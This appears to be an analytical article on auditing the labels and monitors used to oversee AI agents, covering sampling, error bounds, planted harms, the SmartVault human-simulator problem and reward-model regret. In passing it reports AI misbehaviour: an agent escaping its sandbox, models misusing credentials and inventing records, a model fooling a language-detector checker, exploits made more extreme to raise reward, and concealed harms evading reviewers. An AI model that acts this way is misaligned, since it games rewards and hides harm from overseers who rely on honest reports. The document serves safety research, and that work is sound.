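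Other work on such audits makes the same assumption. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the average human label, so its method succeeds if it predicts what people would say. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) treats expert labels as the truth, though it acknowledges that experts may err. This is harmless for many purposes, such as finding out which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where the human answer is correct by definition. But people can be wrong about whether an agent secretly copied a file.

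### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A developer who can tell which cases are risky can find more harm with the same number of reviews. Suppose a risk score picks out 2,000 of the 99,018 cases, and these contain six of the eight severe misses. If reviewers examine 500 of the risky cases and 500 of the rest, the chance of including at least one severe miss rises from 8% to 82%. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer multiplies the harm found among the risky cases by 4 and the harm found among the others by about 194.

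The audit adds variance to the estimate in proportion to the average of σ²/φ, where σ is the standard deviation of a case's harm, given what the developer knows before the audit. For a fixed number of reviews, making φ proportional to σ minimizes this variance. A case with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with about 0.1 for a case with a 1-in-100 chance of doing 1 unit. Reviewers should therefore audit the first case about 100 times as often, although it is 100 times less likely to be harmful.

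Gao and colleagues use the same rule to study people's preferences between chatbot replies. Their method uses earlier audits to identify the kinds of cases where human verdicts are hard to predict, then audits more of them, while giving every case some chance of selection. It needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best rival method needed about 1,100.

Poorly targeted checks can give a less accurate estimate than untargeted ones. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, reviewers checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test. Dividing the checks equally among bands of answers with similar stated confidence gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while dividing them in proportion to each band's size gave 2.46 points. The equal split put too many checks on bands that contained few answers.

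A more serious problem is that the risk score may miss the same failures as the label. Suppose all eight severe misses are among the 97,018 cases with low scores. The split audit then has only a 4% chance of including at least one, half the chance of a plain random audit. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is almost always zero, and it jumps to at least 194,000 units when the audit does include a severe miss. If the developer never audits low-scoring cases, the estimate is wrong even on average.

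Researchers who estimate how often language models produce rare, dangerous outputs face the same difficulty. They make the outputs more common in their samples and then give each a smaller weight. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the weights can become huge if the altered sampling neglects some of the ways the event normally occurs, even when the samples contain many events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, one such method often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero.

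In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, a lightweight filter selected which actions the language model would inspect. This cut token use by 69% but lowered the share of unsafe runs caught from 81.5% to 72.8%. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the filtered audit missed. In five of those runs, the records listed only numbers for the buttons and links the agent clicked, so the filter could not identify what the agent had done.

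Targeting cases by how much harm the agent could have done is safer, because that depends less on the agent's account of what it did. Suppose the agent's permissions limited the harm to 1 unit in 95,018 of the cases, and in the other 4,000 it could have done up to 1,000 units. If reviewers examine 500 cases of each kind and find nothing, the rule of three allows up to 24 misses among the powerful cases and 570 among the rest. The limit on missed harm is then 24,570 units, compared with 297,000 for the plain audit. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%. This calculation fails if the agent can exceed its permissions, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it escaped from its sandbox.

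### A range instead of a number

When the second look is fallible, the developer can still report a range of possible values. Let D be the harm that the second look would find on average if it covered every case labelled safe, and H the harm that is really there. The harm-weighted sensitivity is D/H. If the developer assumes that it is at least L, and that everything the second look finds is real, then

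D ≤ H ≤ D/L.

In the example, D is 809 units and H is 8,010. The range depends heavily on L:

| Assumed lower limit on harm-weighted sensitivity | Range for the missed harm | Contains the true 8,010 units? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 809 to 899 | No |
| 50% | 809 to 1,618 | No |
| 25% | 809 to 3,236 | No |
| 10% | 809 to 8,090 | Yes |
| 1% | 809 to 80,900 | Yes |

The audit cannot determine which row is right, because a perfect second look at a pool with 809 units of missed harm would give the same average result. A developer should therefore report the range for several values of L and the evidence supporting each. Having a second team repeat the audit does not show which row is right either, because estimates from the two teams' lists of findings are too low when both teams tend to miss the same harms.

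The table assumes that the developer knows D exactly. In practice, the measured value of D depends heavily on luck when there are few severe cases. If the reviewers examine everything but find no severe miss, D appears to be nine units, and an L of 10% gives a range of 9 to 90. But if reviewers have only a 10% chance of catching each severe miss, there is at least a 5% chance that as many as 28 severe misses would all go undetected. The upper limit should therefore be above 28,000 units. For a clean random audit of 1,000 cases with a ceiling of 1,000 units per case, the limit of 297,000 must also be divided by L, which gives about three million when L is 10%.

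Epidemiologists faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were untested and the tests were inaccurate. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) combined data from Illinois, New York and Italy with explicit assumptions about the untested population and test accuracy. They reported bounds on the infection rate instead of a single estimate, and found that infections might be substantially more common than the official figures indicated.

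The data can rule out some assumptions. If the second look flags 0.5% of cases and does better than chance, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 0.5%. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, studies tests whose accuracy was measured against another test that also errs. The possible values of the first test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are then linked, and ignoring the link makes the range of possible disease rates unnecessarily wide. This approach still requires some outside knowledge about the reference test. For an AI developer, that means knowing something about how often careful reviewers miss severe harm.

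### Planting harms to test the reviewers

One way to estimate how often reviewers miss harm is to plant known harmful cases among those they examine and count how many they catch. If they catch all 60 planted cases, the rule of three puts their miss rate for such harms below 5%.

The result can be misleading if the planted harms differ in severity from the real misses. Suppose the developer plants 90 minor harms and 10 severe ones. The reviewers in the example would catch 81 of the minor ones and one of the severe ones, or 82% overall. Using 82% for L gives an upper limit of 987 units, but the true figure is 8,010. Weighted by severity, the sensitivity is about 11%, close to the right figure. With only 10 severe harms, however, that result depends on whether the reviewers happened to catch none, one or two of them.

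The planted harms must also be ones that the original label would miss. If two observers each miss 10% of harms and their misses have a correlation of 0.7, the second would catch 90% of typical planted harms but only 27% of those the first missed.

Artificial examples tend to be too easy to catch. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool that records what AI agents do and removes passwords and other credentials from the records. The tool found all 14 credentials its makers had planted. They caution that they had shaped the credentials to match the tool's rules, so the test shows only that the tool removes what it was built to recognise. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of real credentials, a tool that misses 19% of real credentials would have a 5% chance of catching all 14.

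*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared synthetic and original examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI in the material it reads. A detector caught 99.9% of the synthetic attacks, 97.0% of those adapted from existing ones, and 86.2% of the original ones. Its miss rate was more than a hundred times as high for original attacks as for synthetic ones.

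Telling reviewers what to look for can also inflate their measured sensitivity. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models produce replies with ten kinds of hidden manipulation, such as covert advertising or a false claim that most people agree. AI judges then tried to identify the manipulative replies. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% when told which kind to look for, 33% when given descriptions of all ten, and 52% when given only a general description of manipulation. If a developer measured o3's sensitivity under the first condition and used it to correct an audit conducted under the last, the estimated number of manipulative replies would be 38% too low.

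Without a specific description, the miss rate of the newer GPT-5.4 rose from 18% to 27%. Claude Opus 4's fell from 7% to 2%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 66% of the innocent replies. Srivastav and colleagues expect detection to be harder in real use because they made the manipulation overt and confined it to a single reply.

Failures a model produces itself may be more realistic than invented ones. OpenAI has AI auditors vary tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, then uses some of the results to test whether its safeguards would detect the misbehaviour. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The developer could plant only failures originally labelled safe, which would make them more like real misses. But this collection still leaves out any failure the auditors did not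 provoke or did not recognise.

Planted harms are therefore more useful for showing that a second look is weak than for showing that it is strong. If reviewers catch only 40% of planted harms that are easier to find than the real ones, the developer can be fairly sure that they catch no more than 40% of the real ones. If they catch 95% of the planted harms, their sensitivity to the real ones could still be anywhere below that. To use the share caught as the lower limit L, the developer needs reason to believe that the planted harms were at least as hard to find as the real ones.

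## What a measured label accuracy does and does not show

Developers often sum up the quality of their labels in a single figure, such as 99.9% accuracy. The figure seems to support a reassuring argument:

1. The labels agreed with careful checks 99.9% of the time.
2. The unchecked cases resemble the checked ones.
3. All errors matter about equally.
4. A model trained on the labels errs no more than they do.
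5. Therefore, the labels and the model miss little harm.

Every premise holds in some circumstances. The premise about training needs the most scrutiny, because a model can go wrong even when its training labels contain no errors.

### Agreement with a careful check

High accuracy is easy to reach when harm is rare. If one case in a thousand is harmful, someone who marks every case safe will be right 99.9% of the time and miss all the harm. If one case in a hundred is harmful, labels with no false alarms can be 99.9% accurate while missing a tenth of the harmful cases. A developer can make this problem visible by also reporting the share of harmful cases the labels miss, and by comparing the labels' accuracy with that of marking everything safe.

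The premise also assumes that the check is correct. This is reasonable if the check uses evidence that settles the question, such as the weight of the diamond. But if reviewers only rewatch the same footage, any harm that they and the labels both miss counts as an agreement. Adding more reviewers of the same sort helps little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

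### Whether the unchecked cases are similar

A random sample of an agent's cases resembles the rest of that agent's cases, but it may not resemble the cases the agent produces after it changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that judges answers without a reference solution. As the model that wrote the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, and it is still mostly a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way.

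Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a fresh sample. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares ways of predicting which reward model will train a language model best. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was much less informative than accuracy on examples from the training set, and benchmark accuracy correlated negatively with the training results.

A developer can check a new random sample of cases from the current agent to see whether the error rates have changed. The sample should come from the plans the agent carries out, because selecting plans by their labels concentrates the errors.

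### Whether all errors matter equally

This premise is safe if the possible harms are similar in size, or if the labels are no more likely to miss serious harms than minor ones. It was false for the labels that were 99.982% accurate but missed 73% of the harm.

Label accuracy limits the number of misses, since 99.9% accuracy allows at most 100 misses in 100,000 cases. It limits the total harm from those misses only if the harm from a single miss has a known maximum, and the same is true of a clean audit.

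A developer can test the premise by scoring the severity of every error the check finds. However, the check will often find no severe errors because it covers too few cases.

### How training filters or multiplies errors

A trained model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses a "student" model that learns from the labels of weaker "supervisors". In the simplest version, the student inherits the part of the labels' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its squared error is A + B, where A is the error it would have with perfect labels and B is the inherited part. If the labels have a squared error of 5 and A is 2, the student's error is 3 when it can represent 1 of the 5, which is better than the labels, and 6 when it can represent 4, which is worse. Li and Cai's example has the same totals.

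A student model tends to filter out scattered labeling errors because they follow no pattern and are hard to represent. If the errors follow a rule, such as marking everything recorded at night as safe, the student can represent them easily and copies them. Disguises that work every time may well produce such rule-following errors.

A developer cannot tell from unlabelled data alone whether a student has done better or worse than its supervisor, and needs at least some labels known to be correct. Li and Cai show this by constructing two situations with identical unlabelled data. The same student does better than its supervisor in one and worse in the other. Their proofs apply to squared error and to learners whose output depends linearly on the labels, so they do not cover the ordinary fine-tuning of a whole neural network.

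Reinforcement learning can multiply the errors instead of filtering them out. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept wrong answers close to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards answers consistently too high or too low.

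A third checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers, yet it only delayed training. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. So a checker with very low initial accuracy did less lasting damage than one that was wrong less often but accepted bad answers.

Accuracy still has some predictive value. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also report that a far more accurate checker of mathematics answers raised performance by only 0.8 points over a simpler one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model with the first level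 can train a language model much more slowly than one with the second. This happens when the slower one gives nearly the same score to everything the language model usually writes.

Comparing the trained model with the truth after training tests the premise directly. Occasional access to the truth during training also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker at every tenth step, it mostly repaired the training runs that faulty checkers had held back. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the worst collapse.

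### Why mistaken labels favour the human simulator

The premise about training fails in another way for a reporter like the SmartVault's, as Christiano and colleagues discuss in an appendix on data errors. The labels are people's answers, so a reporter that predicts those answers fits the labels as well as any reporter can.

In a training set of 10,000 SmartVault cases, people might wrongly label the diamond safe in 10 because a robber left a convincing fake. A direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in those 10 cases and disagrees with the labels, while a human simulator reports that it is safe and agrees with them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator even though the labels are 99.9% accurate. Random labelling mistakes do not favour the simulator, because neither reporter can predict them.

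Even with every mistake removed, the two reporters would still fit the labels equally well, as they do on a trusted set. Which one training produces would depend on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show how this bias could favour the simulator. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, so they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the translator is more complicated and slower than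 the simulator. A method biased towards simple or fast solutions would then learn the simulator even from perfect data. The simulator might also be able to reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues consider this bias a more fundamental obstacle than mistaken labels. They expect that a method that learned the translator from perfect data would also learn it from data with few enough mistakes, though they do not know how few. Others, such as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, give the mistakes more weight. Yudkowsky expects trouble with sufficiently powerful AI because the best possible predictor of the labels will always model the person who gives them.

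### Four replies to the problem of mistaken labels

The appendix proposes four ways to reduce or tolerate labeling errors. All four could plausibly work for rare, scattered errors, but they work less well when the harm is severe and someone has concealed it.

Penalising only confident mistakes would remove the advantage that a simulator gets from people's arbitrary choices. The developer generates an alternative to each answer and deducts 1 point if a person judges the answer unambiguously worse than the alternative. People can seldom make this judgement about probabilities, however. If the diamond stayed in the room, a forecast of 10% that it would stay is not unambiguously worse than a forecast of 90%. Christiano and colleagues answer that the reporter can describe specific outcomes sampled from the predictor instead of giving probabilities.

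This rule protects an honest answer when people have doubts, but they would have no doubts about a perfect fake. They would confidently judge the answer "the diamond is gone" to be worse, so the honest reporter would lose the point.

Christiano and colleagues would therefore also train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong. The critic may often leave people too unsure to give a label, which is acceptable as long as there remain enough cases in which people are confident and almost never wrong, perhaps once in a billion cases. They think the critic's task is relatively easy for an AI that can predict the events, the human judgement and the truth. They concede that a sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything, but hope that methods such as debate between AIs would prevent this.

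Of the four proposals, this one has the best chance against concealment, because the critic can use information that the labeller lacks. But someone has to reward the critic for raising real doubts rather than invented ones, which is difficult if a theft leaves nothing to check. If the critic only makes people unsure, the concealed thefts drop out of the training set. This removes the wrong labels without adding correct ones, so the reporter still has to generalise to these thefts.

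Learning from fewer examples would reduce the chance of training on a mislabelled one. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the developer can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The chance that a set of 10,000 contains no errors is about 1 in 22,000 at 99.9% accuracy (an error rate of 1 in 1,000), 37% at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and 90% at 1 in 100,000. Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter share parts of the predictor, could favour the simulator. The hardest cases may also need a lot of data, because the honest reporter is complicated.

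Those chances assume that errors are independent. If the same disguise fools people every time a thief uses it, even a smaller set will have an error in every case where the disguise appears. A smaller set helps guard against grave harm mainly because a developer can investigate 10,000 cases much more thoroughly than a billion.

For a training set of a billion examples, the error rate would have to be around 1 in a billion, a million times lower than with 99.9% accuracy. Christiano and colleagues think people might achieve this with enough care, but that taking such care over every example could cost too much. They suggest re-examining only influential outliers. The developer would need some situations where the two reporters give different answers, and would use them to estimate which training examples push the model towards the simulator's answers. People could then label those examples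 more carefully or discard them.

A developer can discard an example without anyone knowing the truth about it. This works even when the error is serious, because the method looks for influence on the model rather than visible harm. But the errors must be few, because if thousands of labels contain the same mistake, none of them is an outlier. The developer also needs to know of situations where appearances are misleading, and may have to stage them.

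### Low error and high regret

The labels often go on to train a reward model, which then becomes the target of further training or search. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of what can happen. A model produces one of three outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model produces it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
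| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Given two different outputs drawn at random, the reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time, because most comparisons are between outputs 1 and 2. But output 3 has the highest reward, so fully optimising the reward makes the model produce output 3 every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, likewise concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good result.

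Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much true reward can be lost when a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. This loss, called regret, is measured against some better way of answering. They measure the reward model's error, ε², as the average squared difference between learned and true reward over the answers the language model normally gives. For any ε up to ¼ and any N above a small constant, there are situations in which the error is at most ε² but the regret is at least about √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the better answers are not rare.

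The square root appears because the average error can be small even when a few answers have large errors. If one answer in N has an error of √N·ε and the others have none, the average squared error is (1/N) × N·ε², which is ε². But a search through N answers will include an answer with the large error about 63% of the time.

For example, suppose almost all answers have a true and learned reward of 0.9, but one in 10,000 has a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The average squared error is only 0.0001, and a check of 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of missing every such answer. The average regret is 0.00009 if the system generates one answer, 0.009 if it picks the answer with the highest learned reward from 100, and 0.57 if it picks from 10,000.

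The theorem shows that such situations exist, but they may not be typical. Huang and colleagues also prove that the regret is never much more than √(N·ε²) plus a term that shrinks as N grows. A small error therefore guarantees a good result for moderate N if the language model already gives good answers often enough.

They measure that last condition by a coverage number, C. If the better policy always gives an answer that the language model gives once in 100 tries, C is 100. For any method of choosing answers and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, the regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²) in some situations. If ε is 0.01, this lower bound is 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. The same measured error is therefore good evidence about behaviour the model often shows, but much weaker evidence about behaviour it rarely shows.

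Huang and colleagues designed a method that limits how far the chosen answer can depart from the model's usual answers. Its regret stays within a constant factor of √(C·ε²) however large N becomes. On grade-school math problems, picking the best of N answers first raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew, but their method avoided the decline.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models proposed designs, and each design received a score that took little compute to calculate. Regret rose from 0.602 with one round of refinement to 0.742 with five, but only if the models saw the score. Under a different standard, for which an exhaustive calculation had found no regret, the same kind of search lowered regret. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports that choosing from 32 candidates instead of 8 increased regret from 0.047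 to 0.083 on a simulated walking task but reduced it on a simulated cheetah task.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the optimisation is weak enough, some proxies with much less information still improve on the status quo.

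The number of errors can also stay the same while each error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues describe a simple model of an AI that can adjust how good its answers are, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. If the developer limits how far the AI's behaviour may change, the AI can raise its reward by making the exploits more extreme without making them more frequent.

### When accuracy is good evidence

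A limit on severity turns an error rate into a limit on harm. If an agent can spend at most $100 on each of 100,000 tasks, and the labels miss an improper purchase in at most 0.1% of tasks, the undetected loss is at most $10,000. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) states a similar bound for training. If no reward is larger than C in either direction, the average reward according to the checker differs from the true average by at most

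2C × TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the checker's probability for any event and the true probability. (This C is unrelated to the coverage number.) If TV is 0.1%, the gap is at most 0.002 when C is 1, but the bound rises to 2 when C is 1,000. The checker must be this close to the truth for the outcomes of the trained model, which a measurement made before training does not establish.

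Accuracy is also more informative if the agent could not influence the observations. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examine agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum reward. They prove that without limits on how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret. This is because every true reward function has an opposite that would produce the same observations under a different pattern of corruption. The robot's data alone therefore cannot show whether the false reward comes from standing in the shower or from baking cakes.

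The developer therefore has to know something about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues consider two assumptions. The first is that developers have ensured the reward is correct in a set of safe states, such as being back in the laboratory. The second is that the number of corrupt states elsewhere is limited. A measured accuracy resembles the second assumption and is not enough by itself. Even under both assumptions, agents that try to correct for the corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret. Everitt and colleagues had more success with "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from outside it. For labels, this means measuring accuracy with evidence that the agent could not reach.

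The check must also be independent of the labels. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people can become overconfident in an AI's safety by treating individually sound pieces of evidence as if they were independent. If each of three checks has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, independent checks would all pass it 0.1% of the time. But if all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all pass the system when the assumption is false, they would all pass it at least 5% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for research by AI agents, because the agents share weights, training processes and data.

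### Accuracy by agent and by severity

Gupta and Joshi propose a standard for reporting the errors of automatic checkers. It covers the checker's two error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, deliberate attempts to fool AI judges, a trusted reward recorded alongside the training reward, and results for each category of problem. It does not cover how severe the errors are, which matters little for mathematics problems but a great deal for harm.

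The table shows what reporting severity would add. It splits the example's 100,000 episodes between two invented agents. As before, a severe harm is 1,000 times as bad as a minor one.

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Label accuracy | 99.984% | 99.980% |
| Minor harms missed | 6 of 600 | 4 of 390 |
| Severe harms missed | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Share of total harm missed | 44% | 94% |

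The two accuracies are almost identical, but the labels miss less than half of the earlier agent's harm and nearly all of the later agent's. A developer would have to estimate these figures from audits, and should also state:

- how people chose the cases to check, and which version of the agent produced them
- what evidence the check used that the labels did not, and whether the agent could have altered it
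- what share of planted harms the check caught at each level of severity
- the most harm that a single case could do, and what enforces that limit
- whether anyone used the labels to train the agent or to choose which agent to release.

The report should also give the number of severe cases, because a miss rate based on a few cases is very uncertain. If the severe cases in the table were random samples, the 95% intervals for their miss rates would run from 7% to 93% for the earlier agent and from 54% to 100% for the later one. These intervals are too wide to establish that the labels do worse on the later agent, but they make it unlikely that the labels catch most of its severe harms, which an accuracy of 99.980% could not show.
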